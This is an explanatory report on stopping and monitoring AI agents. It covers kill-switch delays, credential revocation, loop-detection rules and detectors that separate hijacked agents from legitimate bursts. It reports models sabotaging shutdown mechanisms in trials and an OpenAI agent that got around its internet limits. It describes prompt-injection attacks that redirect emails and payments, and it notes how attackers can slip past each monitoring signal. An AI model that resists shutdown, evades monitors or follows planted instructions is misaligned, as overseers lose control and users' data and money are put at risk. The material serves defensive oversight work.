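NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes a statement from OpenAI that at most 35 seconds pass between the stop instruction and the point where further progress is impossible. The delay comes from stored authorizations, the same trade-off that Richer described in 2015. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because research teams write their own job code and change it often, but all jobs get model output through a few central routes. Control Room therefore doesn't need the job's cooperation. This matters because some models have resisted being switched off. Kelly's *AI Agent Kill Switches*, a post for the vendor Waxell, cites experiments by Palisade Research with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism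 to finish their task, and some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The models differed widely, so the highest figure is a poor guide to how a typical agent behaves, but it is a good reason to keep the check out of the agent's reach.

Such a system also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engines deny all requests, which engineers call "fail-closed". At the launch, this applied to research on frontier models and was due to cover the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A bank that uses introspection faces the same choice when it can't reach the authorization server. Accepting tokens anyway would let an attacker who can knock out the server undo a revocation, but refusing them would mean that a server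 fault halts every agent.

Control Room stops model output but does not revoke credentials. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may keep running after it loses its authorization. A script that an agent launched before the stop could presumably also keep running, with whatever keys it has. CIOL also says OpenAI has not released independent test results, a count of the jobs it has stopped, or figures on false alerts. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI and applies to its own research systems, so it can't be used to estimate the delay at a bank or a cloud provider.

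### How many calls get through

The delays add up, and the agent works through all of them. A simple formula gives the result:

**calls after onset = rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)**

Onset is the first bad call. Detection ends with the alarm, decision ends with the order to revoke, and propagation ends when the service refuses the agent. The table applies the formula to an agent that makes four calls a second. The figures are illustrative, but the 35 seconds match Control Room's maximum and the 30 minutes match the time OpenAI gives its staff to show that an alarm is false.

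| Case | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Calls after onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rule revokes access, and the service keeps replies for 35 seconds | 10 s | 0 s | 35 s | 180 |
| A person takes 30 minutes to decide, with the same service | 10 s | 1,800 s | 35 s | 7,380 |
| A rule revokes only the refresh token, and a self-contained access token has 50 minutes left at onset | 10 s | 0 s | 2,990 s | 12,000 |
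| A person takes 30 minutes to revoke the refresh token, with the same access token | 10 s | 1,800 s | 1,190 s | 12,000 |

The first two rows show that waiting for a person adds 7,200 calls. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would remove 140 of the 180 calls in the first row but fewer than 2 per cent of those in the second, so paying for a faster network of services makes more sense when revocation doesn't wait for a person.

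In the last two rows, taking half an hour to decide doesn't prolong the agent's access, provided the agent doesn't renew its access token in the meantime. The token works until it expires, whether the refresh token is revoked at once or 30 minutes later. A company that uses long-lived, self-contained tokens should therefore shorten their lifetimes before automating its alarms, because automation alone wouldn't end access any sooner.

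The remaining factor is the call rate, which a rule can lower before anyone makes a decision. If the alarm in the second row also slows the agent to one call a second, the agent makes 40 calls before the alarm and 1,835 after it. This cuts the total from 7,380 to 1,875, and an agent doing legitimate work can continue at the slower rate.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. At the invented rate of four calls a second, 15 minutes plus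 two and a half hours comes to 39,600 calls. An automatic stop with a 35-second delay would have reduced that to 3,740, of which 3,600 would have been due to the time taken to raise the alarm.

The formula assumes a steady rate of calls and doesn't measure the harm each call does. Even in the best case, one of the 180 calls could delete a database, and revocation can't prevent a harmful first call. If an agent has several credentials, each service also has its own propagation time. If the mail service refuses the accounts agent after 35 seconds but the bank takes 50 minutes, the faster mail cutoff does not protect the suppliers.

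### What revocation leaves undone

A call that a service has already accepted usually runs to completion. Kelly divides a full stop into four jobs: ending the run, revoking the agent's authority, settling work in progress and dealing with any agents it has started. Each happens in a different system and can fail separately. Waxell sells a product that does these jobs, but the division is still sensible.

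Even cancelling a job may not stop work already in progress. Sanjeet (2025), a user of Microsoft's support forum, cancelled a background job on the Azure OpenAI service and checked on it a few minutes later. The job showed as completed, with the full response available. A volunteer moderator called this a known limitation. This is one user's report about one service, and the job only generated text. If a payment service behaved the same way, an operator might cancel a transfer, see it marked as cancelled and then find that the money had been sent.

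Revoking a credential partway through a task can leave things worse than if the task had never started. Suppose the accounts agent has to pay an invoice and then mark the order as paid, and its credential is revoked between the two calls. The bank has sent €1,840, but the order database still shows the invoice as open, so the next agent or clerk may pay it again. A unique reference number on each payment would let the bank reject the duplicate. The stopped agent can't correct the database because it no longer has access, so the responders need their own credentials to do it.

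Other programs may also be waiting for the agent. Waxell's software, as Kelly describes it, distinguishes failed runs from those that were interrupted or that a policy blocked. A program that waits only for success or failure will hang forever when a policy stops the agent. AWS's quarantine event addresses this if someone has built the fallback paths in advance.

Agents can start other agents. If the accounts agent assigns each supplier to a sub-agent with its own token, revoking the parent's token may not stop the sub-agents. OAuth's cascade revokes only tokens that come from the same grant, so a sub-agent that obtained a separate grant can keep working. Kelly cites advice from Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI, that the software running the agents should record which agent started which, since no one can rely on a model to track every sub-agent it has started. Without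 that record, a responder would have to search each issuer's logs for tokens that might belong to the same task.

The company cannot cancel some credentials itself. An API key for an outside data provider is valid until the provider disables it, and the provider may offer only a web page or a support desk for doing so. If a gateway holds the outside keys and makes the calls on the agent's behalf, the company can cut off the agent at the gateway while the key itself stays valid. Kelly concedes that Waxell's gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, and an agent that has its own copy of a key can bypass it. A responder who suspects that the key has leaked still has to contact the provider.

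Revocation procedures also become unreliable when nobody uses them. In Kelly's example, a change to how tokens refresh causes the revocation request to return an error that no one reads. He prefers controls that run in normal operation, such as one that ends an agent's run when the agent stops sending a regular signal. Short-lived tokens have the same advantage because they expire many times a day, so ordinary testing can find, before an emergency, a service that fails to enforce the expiry.

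### One credential for each agent

Suppose twenty agents share one API key for the order database, and one of them starts deleting records. The database log shows the key but not the agent, so the responder can't tell from the log which agent is at fault. Revoking the key also stops the other nineteen. If replacing it everywhere takes 40 minutes, the company can either shut down nineteen healthy agents for that time or leave the faulty one connected until the new key is in place.

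A responder facing that choice will probably hesitate, which adds to the decision time in the formula. An automatic rule revokes the key immediately, so a false alarm about any one agent halts all twenty. If each agent sets off one false alarm a month, those 20 alarms cause 400 agent stoppages with a shared key, compared with 20 if each agent has its own.

If each agent has its own credential, the log shows which agent was responsible, and revoking that credential affects nothing else. Agents on AWS need separate roles for the same reason, since a deny-all policy on a shared role would block every program that uses it. If an agent uses the clerk's own mail token, revoking the token may also lock the clerk out of the mailbox just when someone needs to warn the suppliers.

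A company can go further and issue a separate token for each session. If the accounts agent is handling thirty invoices, each in its own session, and a planted instruction hijacks one session, the company can revoke that session's token and let the other twenty-nine finish.

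## Repeated tool calls as a warning sign

A program can count an agent's tool calls without understanding them, so repetition is the easiest sign of trouble to detect and probably the fastest. But an agent that calls tools repeatedly may be stuck, hijacked or just busy, and how useful the count is depends on what the program counts.

### Three kinds of repetition

"Repetition" in a trace can mean a high call rate (many calls in a short time, whatever they contain), identical calls (the same tool with the same arguments), or varied calls that bring the task no closer to completion.

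High call rates, identical calls and lack of progress often occur separately. An agent that reads 240 different files in a minute has a high call rate, but it makes no identical calls and gets a lot done. An agent that checks once an hour whether a parcel has arrived makes 72 identical calls in three days, at a very low rate. An agent that rewords the same failed search every three minutes makes 40 different calls in two hours without learning anything.

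Some loops repeat a sequence of several calls. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, show an agent in a text game that kept examining, opening and closing a microwave. A counter that compares each call only with the one before it would miss most of this cycle. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) therefore uses separate checks for the same call in three consecutive steps, a repeated pattern of several calls, and long stretches of very similar calls. When a check detects one of these, the software notifies the agent and lets it continue.

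Identical calls can also be sensible if something has changed between them, as when an agent reruns a test after each edit to a program. Yu and colleagues therefore count an action as a repeat only if the agent takes it in the same observed state, such as being in the same location and holding the same objects.

### Why agents loop

An error message often doesn't stop an agent from trying the same thing again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small language models to find out why. An agent's host normally adds each failed call, word for word, to the text the model reads before its next step. When the models had a choice of four possible calls, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83 per cent of the effect, because language models tend to copy what they have just read. Clearer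 error messages made almost no difference.

The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents, and the effect was weaker in the larger models. Unclear errors can still mislead a much better model, as the timeouts did in the earlier example of the 40 identical support tickets.

Removing failed calls from an agent's context can lead to more repetition than keeping them. In a second experiment, Gumaan let a model with half a billion parameters attempt 24 tasks, and 31 per cent of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the host deleted each failed attempt from the context, the share rose to 80 per cent. The model always chose its most probable output, so the same context produced the same call. Hosts often shorten or summarize old steps when a long task fills the context, which could also remove an agent's record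 of its failures. Most agents' outputs have some randomness, though, which would vary the calls.

Other loops continue because nobody gave them a stopping rule. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. In one loop, a planner keeps asking the model for a plan until the software can read the answer, with no cap on attempts. The affected projects are only 0.7 per cent of the total, but the scan detects only flaws visible in the code. It would miss an agent that makes no progress within a generous limit, and it doesn't measure how often the 68 loops ran out of control in practice.

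A vague goal has a similar effect. *Runaway Tool Loops*, a page from PolicyLayer, a vendor of agent controls, describes goals so loose that no result counts as finished, and pairs of agents in which one keeps requesting improvements and the other keeps supplying them. PolicyLayer reports that one such pair ran up a $47,000 bill in 11 days. It calls the case only partly verified, because it found no named victim and the posts about it seem to share one author. The account also lists four successive weekly bills before the final total, and four weeks cannot fit into 11 days.

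### How often they loop

Some models repeat identical calls far more often than others. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) measured the share of tasks in which an agent made at least one call twice with the same arguments. On 1,000 multi-part search questions, the share among agents that chose one call at a time was 0.4 per cent with Qwen3-235B, 0.6 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini, 39.5 per cent with GPT-5 mini and 45.5 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. When the experimenters limited the search tool to one result, so that searches failed more often, Gemini's share rose to 66.9 per cent. It was 13.9 per cent when the model wrote a full plan first and revised it after failures.

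If a company switches models, identical tool calls could become a hundred times more common without any attack. Within one model family, larger models seem to loop less, according to *TIDE* (2026), but size doesn't reliably predict looping across families.

Agents often recover from loops without help. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), agents followed links from one Wikipedia page to reach another. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13 per cent of the easy tasks and recovered in 62 per cent of those cases. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B each looped in 73 per cent of the medium tasks, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29 per cent of those cases and Llama in 17 per cent. An alarm at the first sign of a loop would have been unnecessary in most of Gemini's looping runs on easy tasks, but in only about one in six of Llama's on medium tasks.

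The best-known count of agent failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes its data as 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, which a language model sorted into 14 types of failure. Repeating completed steps made up 15.7 per cent of the failures, and not recognizing when to stop made up 12.4 per cent, according to *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). The frequencies of individual types changed between revisions of MAST, so *Maat* (2026), a paper on checking the work of groups of agents, omits them.

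At least one kind of loop has become rarer. In 23.4 per cent of GPT-4's failed coding runs in an older study, the agent made a faulty edit, got an error and tried again until it ran out of steps. *RepoLaunch* (2026) puts the share below 4 per cent for newer models, though here too a language model classified the runs. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so a company should measure its own agents before it sets a limit.

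### When an attacker causes the repetition

An attacker can deliberately make an agent repeat tool calls. MITRE, an American non-profit, describes one such attack, *Agentic Resource Consumption*, in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Planted instructions or tampered tool data make an agent carry out expensive or pointless tool calls. These drain the victim's API budget, one request triggers a great many more, or the agent keeps delegating tasks to itself until the system stalls. Such an agent has been hijacked under the definition given earlier, even though it steals nothing.

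*Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which prompt injection succeeded in causing endless loops more than 80 per cent of the time. An attacker may not need to create the loop. Hou and colleagues point out that ordinary input, such as a document or a support ticket, can keep an existing unlimited loop running if the model's output determines when the loop ends.

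MITRE's broader ATLAS entry, *Cost Harvesting*, distinguishes attacks that send many simple queries from those that send a few demanding ones. A call counter gives both kinds of query the same weight, although ten €5 calls do more damage than a thousand one-cent calls. A detector for this attack should measure cost as well as the number of calls.

If a loop is enough to automatically revoke the accounts agent's credentials, an attacker who can trigger a loop can also stop the company from paying its suppliers. This is a reason to prefer a milder first response to repetition.

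### Three detection rules

Each kind of repetition has its own detection rule. For a high call rate, the usual choice is a token bucket. Its tokens are just units in a counter, unrelated to access tokens. The rule works as follows:

1. When a run starts, give it a bucket with a fixed number of tokens.
2. Add tokens at a steady rate, but never above the bucket's capacity.
3. Before each call, remove one token, or more if the call is expensive.
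4. If there aren't enough tokens, refuse the call.

*How to prevent a malicious tool call from hijacking your AI agent*, by Arcjet, which sells such controls, includes sample code for a bucket of 10 tokens that gains 5 a minute. An agent that attempts four calls a second would use up the 10 tokens in about three seconds and then get 5 calls a minute. Over ten minutes, about 60 of its 2,400 attempts would succeed. But an agent that normally makes 6 calls a minute would empty the bucket in about ten minutes, and the rule would then refuse one call in six. The refill rate has to exceed the agent's long-run average call rate, and the capacity has to cover its largest normal burst.

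For identical calls, the rule compares fingerprints, which are short codes that a program computes from a piece of text:

1. After each call, take the tool's name, the arguments and the result.
2. Remove details that change by themselves, such as timestamps and request numbers, and put the arguments in a fixed order.
3. Compute the fingerprint and add one to its count for this run.
4. Raise an alarm when any count reaches a limit, such as three.

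The choice of three has some support. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) begins testing agents at the third repetition, on the grounds that people rarely try the same thing more often than that. The second step is just as important, because a single timestamp would make every fingerprint unique. Yu and colleagues leave the step number and the history out of their comparison for this reason.

If the rule also compares results, a repeated test with a new outcome doesn't count as a repeat, but the third call has already happened when the alarm goes off. That is too late for a payment, so a rule for payments should compare the tool and arguments before each call runs and refuse a second payment for the same invoice.

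The third rule, a progress test, records each result in a run and raises an alarm after a set number of calls without a new result. This catches an agent that keeps rewording a failed search, provided each search returns the same empty result.

New text doesn't always mean progress, so some systems add a second stage. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), which aims to cut the cost of coding agents, first uses a simple rule to flag possible loops. A language model then reads a digest that includes the last 24 actions and judges whether the failures are changing or the agent is narrowing down the problem. The model is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. The digest excludes the task and file contents, which probably also makes it harder for planted text to influence the model, although the agent's own commands could still contain some.

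### One request, forty calls

All three rules have to run where the agent makes its tool calls. Many web services instead limit requests at their entry point, for instance to ten a minute per user. If a user sends one request, "process the support queue", and the agent calls the refund tool forty times while working on it, the entry point counts one request and allows all forty calls, as Arcjet explains. A token bucket that removes one token for each call inside the run would remove forty.

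Arcjet advises a budget for each run, but its sample code assigns one bucket to each user, so one busy run could block the user's other agents. A separate bucket for each run avoids this, but an agent that keeps starting new runs gets a full bucket each time. A company can use both, with a small bucket for each run and a larger one for the credential.

Nested loops create the same gap. If a sub-agent may make ten calls and its parent starts it 50 times, the total can reach 500 calls without any sub-agent breaking its limit. Hou and colleagues treat such an inner limit as ineffective unless it also covers the outer loop. Sub-agents' calls should therefore draw on the parent's bucket as well.

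The time window can leave another gap. A sample policy from PolicyLayer caps calls at 500 per session, but its counter covers only one hour. An agent that made 8 calls a minute all day would total 480 an hour and never reach the cap.

### Fifteen calls in a minute

Suppose an agent averages 6 calls a minute, and an engineer sets an alarm for any minute with 15 or more. If the calls occur independently at a constant average rate, the number in each minute follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of an alarm is

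$$P(X \ge 15) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{14} \frac{e^{-6}\,6^k}{k!} \approx 0.0014$$

This is about 0.14 per cent of minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so an agent that runs all day would set off about two false alarms.

Real agents' tool calls are burstier than this. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of traces from agents that develop scientific ideas, contains 37,361 model messages with at least one tool call. These messages averaged 3.27 calls each, with a maximum of 13. Calls that arrive together aren't independent, so the Poisson formula gives too low a figure.

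If the same agent sends its calls in groups of three, with an average of two groups a minute, it still averages 6 calls a minute, but now five groups are enough to set off the alarm. The table gives the expected number of false alarms for three thresholds. Auth0's *Do Not Let Your AI Go Rogue, Guard Against Agentic Misalignment* (2026) suggests flagging an agent at two to three times its baseline, which here means 12 to 18 calls.

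| Alarm threshold | Calls arrive singly | Calls arrive in threes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 a minute | 29 a day | 206 a day |
| 15 a minute | 2 a day | 76 a day |
| 18 a minute | 1 every 12 days | 24 a day |

With a threshold of 15 calls a minute, grouping alone raises the number of false alarms from 2 to 76, even if the groups arrive at a constant rate. An uneven rate can also cause false alarms. An agent that is idle half the day and makes 12 single calls a minute during the other half still averages 6 a minute, but it would set off about 164. An engineer should therefore set the threshold from recorded per-minute call counts for that agent, not from its average. How many alarms are correct depends on how rare attacks are, and a later section calculates this.

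### Four traces

The following test applies the three rules to four tasks. The bucket holds 40 tokens and gains 10 a minute. The fingerprint rule raises an alarm at the third match, and the progress test raises one after ten calls in a row without a new result. These settings are invented, and the rules only raise alarms, so the calls continue. The last three columns show the call at which each rule first raises an alarm.

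| Trace | Pace | Token bucket | Fingerprint | Progress test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polling a slow build for 20 minutes | One call every 10 seconds | Never | 3rd call, after 20 seconds | 11th call, after 100 seconds |
| Paging through 200 records, one per call | Two calls a second | 44th call, after 22 seconds | Never | Never |
| Retrying a failed login with small changes | One call every 5 seconds | 236th call, after 20 minutes | Never | 11th call, after 50 seconds |
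| Sending one message to 300 recipients | Four calls a second | 42nd call, after 10 seconds | Never | 11th call, after 2.5 seconds |

In the first trace, a program is compiling and the agent checks every ten seconds whether it has finished. The status is always "still running", so two rules raise an alarm although the agent is doing its job. Exempting the status tool from both rules and giving it a time limit would fix this. If builds normally take 20 minutes, an alarm at 40 minutes would catch one that has hung.

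The record task trips only the bucket, and whether it does depends on how many records each call returns. With 20 records per call, the agent would need ten calls and would trip no rule. The rules would also give the same results for an agent reading the records to leak them. They are more useful when paging breaks. An agent that keeps requesting the first page would trip the fingerprint rule, and one that keeps requesting empty pages past the end of the list would trip the progress test.

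The login attempts are the most suspicious of the four, but the bucket takes 20 minutes to react to them. The fingerprint rule never reacts, because each attempt has a new password or user name. The progress test works well because every attempt returns "access denied". Counting failures is even faster. Auth0's sample circuit breaker trips after more than five failed actions, so it would trip on the sixth attempt, after 25 seconds. None of these rules distinguishes an agent that misread a user name from one that is guessing passwords to get past an obstacle or one that is following planted instructions.

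The mailing could be a notice about new opening hours or a fraudulent request for payment. Its calls differ only in the recipient, and every result is "sent" once the software removes the message numbers. The progress test therefore raises an alarm even though each call may be doing what the user requested. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office agents, counts consecutive calls to the same tool with different arguments but warns that this measures repetition, not recovery from errors.

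The failed logins and the mailing set off the same two rules, so even combining all three rules can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone has to know more than how often the calls repeat, including what the user requested and what the calls contain.

### What a repetition alarm can justify

Repetition can be good evidence that an agent is failing at its task. Yu and colleagues ran a fast decision model called Jev on 334 tasks in text games. Jev repeated an action in the same state in 135 of the 137 tasks it failed, and in 24 of the 197 where it succeeded. But the games define every state exactly, and a run could last 100 actions, which gave a failing agent plenty of time to repeat itself.

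The link between repetition and failure is weaker in some other tests. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) found that a simple threshold for how much a coding run circled back identified failures with 95.6 per cent precision. But on a second benchmark, where agents could use only a fixed set of tools, successful and failed runs had the same structure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 per cent of its successful traces and only 59 per cent of its failed ones. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,500 coding runs and found that search loops were the most stable clue to failure across many runs, but could not be used to judge a single run. Two agents in that study fixed the same bug, one in 10 steps and the other in 49.

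These studies measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether an attacker controlled them. A hijacked agent may complete the attacker's task without repeating anything. If a hidden line in the invoice makes the accounts agent send €1,840 to a fraudster, the agent needs only one payment call, which won't trigger any of the three rules. Repetition rules limit the damage from loops and bulk actions, but a company can't rely on them to find hijacked agents.

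Repetition alone is therefore a good reason to interrupt an agent but a weak reason to revoke its credential. Waiting for the agent to stop by itself is risky. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), only 18 per cent of failed coding runs ended soon after the agent made an unrecoverable error. Blocking only the repeated call can be enough. When Yu and colleagues replaced each repeated action with the model's next choice, the model's success rate rose from 39 to 62 per cent in one game and from 54 to 66 per cent in another.

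The right interruption depends on what the next call could do. For the build, a notice to the agent is enough. The login tool should refuse further attempts until someone has checked the account. The system should pause the mailing within seconds, because sent messages can't be recalled. A pause also lets the agent continue from the 42nd recipient if the mailing turns out to be legitimate.

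## Telling a hijacked agent from a legitimate burst

The number of tool calls is a weak signal of a hijack, because a hijack may need only one call while legitimate work can take thousands. Other signals are more informative, but harmless events can produce all of them, and attackers can avoid most of them.

### A burst of 695 commits and a single email

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says he ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at the same time at the peak. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

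The agents saved their work in commits, which are recorded sets of changes to the code. They made 6,502 commits in all, averaging about 25 an hour, but they made 695 in the busiest hour and 58 in the busiest minute. An alarm set at 75 commits an hour, about three times the average, would have gone off in 16 different hours. On the busiest morning, the agents made 5 commits between 8 and 9 o'clock, 458 in the next hour and 695 in the hour after that. A rule that revoked their access at that point would have stopped dozens of agents that were doing what Sumner had asked.

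The result also depends on what the rule counts. In one hour on 4 May, the agents made 3 commits but added 251,616 lines of code. In the busiest hour for commits, they added 44,000 lines.

The burst was legitimate, but some of the agents were confused and disrupted each other's work, which the commit rate did not show. About two minutes into the main run, one agent ran a command that sets aside unfinished changes, and another ran the command that restores them. A reset that discards unsaved work followed. Sumner then changed the agents' instructions to forbid these commands.

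Bursts like this may become common. Anthropic says its developers, working individually, migrated ten code packages in one month, ranging from tens to hundreds of thousands of lines.

A hijacked agent can also produce a trace that looks normal. Suppose a clerk asks the accounts agent to email the payroll file to the company's auditor, and the agent finds the file, attaches it and sends the message. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which planted text changes the recipient of an email that the user requested. If that happened here, the trace would show the same three calls in the same order, and only the address would differ. Every employee's salary data would go to the wrong recipient without any increase in the number of tool calls.

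### Six other signals

The table compares six signals that don't depend on repetition. "Burst" means a legitimate burst of the agent's usual work.

| Signal | What it helps to separate | Harmless event that looks the same | How an attacker can influence it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tool or destination new to this agent | A hijack or stolen key from a burst | The company adds a supplier or a tool | Use only familiar tools and destinations |
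| A sensitive read followed by an outward send | Data theft from a burst or a simple loop | The payroll file goes to the auditor | Disguise the data, or wait and send it in a later session |
| An argument that comes from untrusted text | A hijack from a burst or an agent's own mistake | An invoice states the supplier's real account number | Plant the text in a source the company trusts |
| An action the user's request doesn't explain | A hijack, or some kinds of confusion, from a burst | The task needs a step the user didn't mention | Make the action look like part of the task |
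| Repeated permission refusals | A thief or an overstepping agent from a burst | An administrator has just narrowed the agent's permissions | Stay within the permissions, or cause refusals on purpose |
| Use from an unexpected machine | A stolen key from a hijack, confusion or a burst | The company moves the agent to a new server | Send the calls through a machine the company uses |

A new destination is easy to detect because software can compare each address with a list of past ones. This check would flag the redirected payroll email if the attacker's address had never appeared before. But it would also flag the first message to every new supplier, and it would constantly flag a sales agent that writes to strangers. The signal is most useful for agents that regularly write to the same few contacts.

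A rule for sensitive reads requires a way to identify sensitive data. A company could, for example, label the payroll folder and mark any session that opens it. Any later message from that session to an outside address would then raise an alarm, including the legitimate one to the auditor. An approved list of recipients for each label would allow the message to the auditor and still block the one to the attacker. Without labels, nearly everything Sumner's agents did would look suspicious, because they read source code and published changes to it thousands of times.

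Requiring every important argument to come from the user works for the payroll email, since the clerk named the auditor. It fails for the invoice in the earlier example because the account number comes from an attachment, as it does with most invoices. For payments, a better rule is to compare the account number with the company's own supplier records, which also catches ordinary invoice fraud.

Permission refusals are the weakest evidence of a hijack, because confused agents also produce many of them. An agent that misspells a folder name and tries variations can get 20 refusals in a minute. As with loops, an attacker can also trigger the alarm on purpose, in this case by planting an instruction that sends the agent to a locked folder 20 times, so revoking credentials is a poor first response.

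Two signals together are stronger evidence of a hijack than either alone if they have different harmless causes. Agents often message new recipients and often send payroll data, but they should rarely send payroll data to a new recipient. Combining a high call rate with a high bill adds little, because more calls raise the bill.

### Baselines for each agent

A baseline of normal tool use only makes sense for a single agent or a group of very similar agents. For a customer-support agent, AWS suggests measuring the number of outgoing emails and how often the agent retrieves data across customers. For a coding agent, it suggests measuring commits and commands, and for a data-analysis agent, the number of queries and how often they combine tables.

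Suppose a support agent normally sends 400 emails a day and a coding agent sends 2. If every agent's alarm goes off at 500 emails a day, the support agent has reasonable room for a burst, but a hijacked coding agent could send 499 without triggering its alarm. If the coding agent's alarm went off at 10 instead, it could send only 9.

AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation, because they cause fewer false alarms than fixed limits. But an adaptive baseline can drift with an attack. If a hijacked agent sends 5 per cent more email each day, it will be sending about ten times as much after 47 days, although no day looks much different from the one before. A fixed ceiling above the moving baseline would stop this gradual increase.

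AWS also suggests scoring how well an agent works, including whether it chooses the right tools and completes its tasks. A sudden drop in these scores can give an earlier warning than call counts. But it would probably reveal a confused agent sooner than a careful hijack, because an agent that sends the payroll file to both the auditor and an attacker has still completed its task.

New agents have no history to compare with. AWS lists anomaly detection without an established baseline as a common mistake, which leads to both false alarms and missed attacks. Some arithmetic shows how much history a company needs. If an agent hasn't used a tool in *n* independent sessions, the highest share of sessions in which it might normally use that tool, at 95 per cent confidence, is

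$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 20 sessions, this is about 14 per cent. The agent could legitimately need the tool every week or so, which means an alarm at its first use would be weak evidence of a hijack. After 300 sessions the figure is 1 per cent, and a first use is more surprising.

Until a new agent has its own baseline, a company can borrow the baseline of an older agent with the same job, or give the new agent narrow permissions. It should also check the new agent's first traces by hand, because if an attacker already controls the agent while the company records its baseline, the baseline will include the attack as normal behaviour.

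Even a long history wouldn't have helped predict the Bun burst, because nobody had translated Bun before. The simplest solution is to declare such a burst in advance. AWS's guidance has no step for this, but Sumner could have estimated the burst's size, because he tried the process on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. If each of those 3 had taken 40 tool calls (an invented figure), the full translation would have needed about 58,000.

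A declaration for the Bun project could have allowed 64 agents to make up to 700 commits an hour to one branch until 14 May, with a limit on the total cost. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at normal prices, so the declaration has to cover spending alarms too. It should raise only the rate and cost limits. If one of the 64 agents had sent an email or run the reset command, the alarm should still have gone off.

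The agent must not be able to write its own declaration. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text instructing it to declare a burst of 5,000 emails and then send them. Each declaration also needs an end date, or an attacker who takes over an agent in June could use the higher limits meant for May.

### Rules learned from normal traces

A detector can learn the usual order and content of an agent's calls instead of just counting them. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this with logs from a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway records the input and output of every call, so the method works even when a company can't see the agent's prompts or reasoning.

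One of their test agents works for a clinic. It reads a patient's symptoms, chooses a department and fetches that department's checklist. TraceAegis works as follows:

1. It collects normal traces and sorts the tools into levels. Tools that have to run earlier get a higher level, and tools that can run in either order share one.
2. It splits each trace into short units. If a patient has a sore ankle and anxiety, one unit ends with orthopaedics and the other with psychiatry.
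3. A language model summarizes similar units as rules, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis flags it if its units don't match the order of earlier ones.
5. If the order is familiar, TraceAegis checks the content against the rules. A patient with foot pain whom the agent refers to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. They created 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces had a sequence of calls that never occurs in normal work, and the other half had a normal sequence with the wrong content. The table compares how the language model DeepSeek-V3 performed by itself and as part of TraceAegis. Recall is the share of abnormal traces that the detector flagged, whether or not an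 attacker was involved.

| Agent | Detector | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 94.0% | 77.7% |
| Clinic | TraceAegis | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 95.0% | 75.7% |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis | 93.0% | 93.3% |

TraceAegis's biggest gain over the model alone was in catching normal sequences with the wrong content, as in the redirected payroll email. It flagged 148 of the 150 in the clinic test, while the model alone flagged 113. Without the levels, the rules mixed up visits to different departments, and precision in the clinic test fell to 65 per cent. The language model also matters, since TraceAegis's recall on the purchasing agent was only 71 per cent with the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

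TraceAegis's published accuracy figures are consistent with testing on 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces in each of two settings, a clinic and a purchasing department. If so, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 10 of the 300 normal clinic traces (3 per cent) and about 21 of the 300 normal purchasing traces (7 per cent). Abnormal traces are much rarer in real use, so a far smaller share of its flags would be correct.

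Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that searches code for security flaws. The company's testers hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. In some runs, the agent then wrote its report before verifying its findings, and in others it ran a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such anomalies. This test was more realistic than the clinic test, but Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for it.

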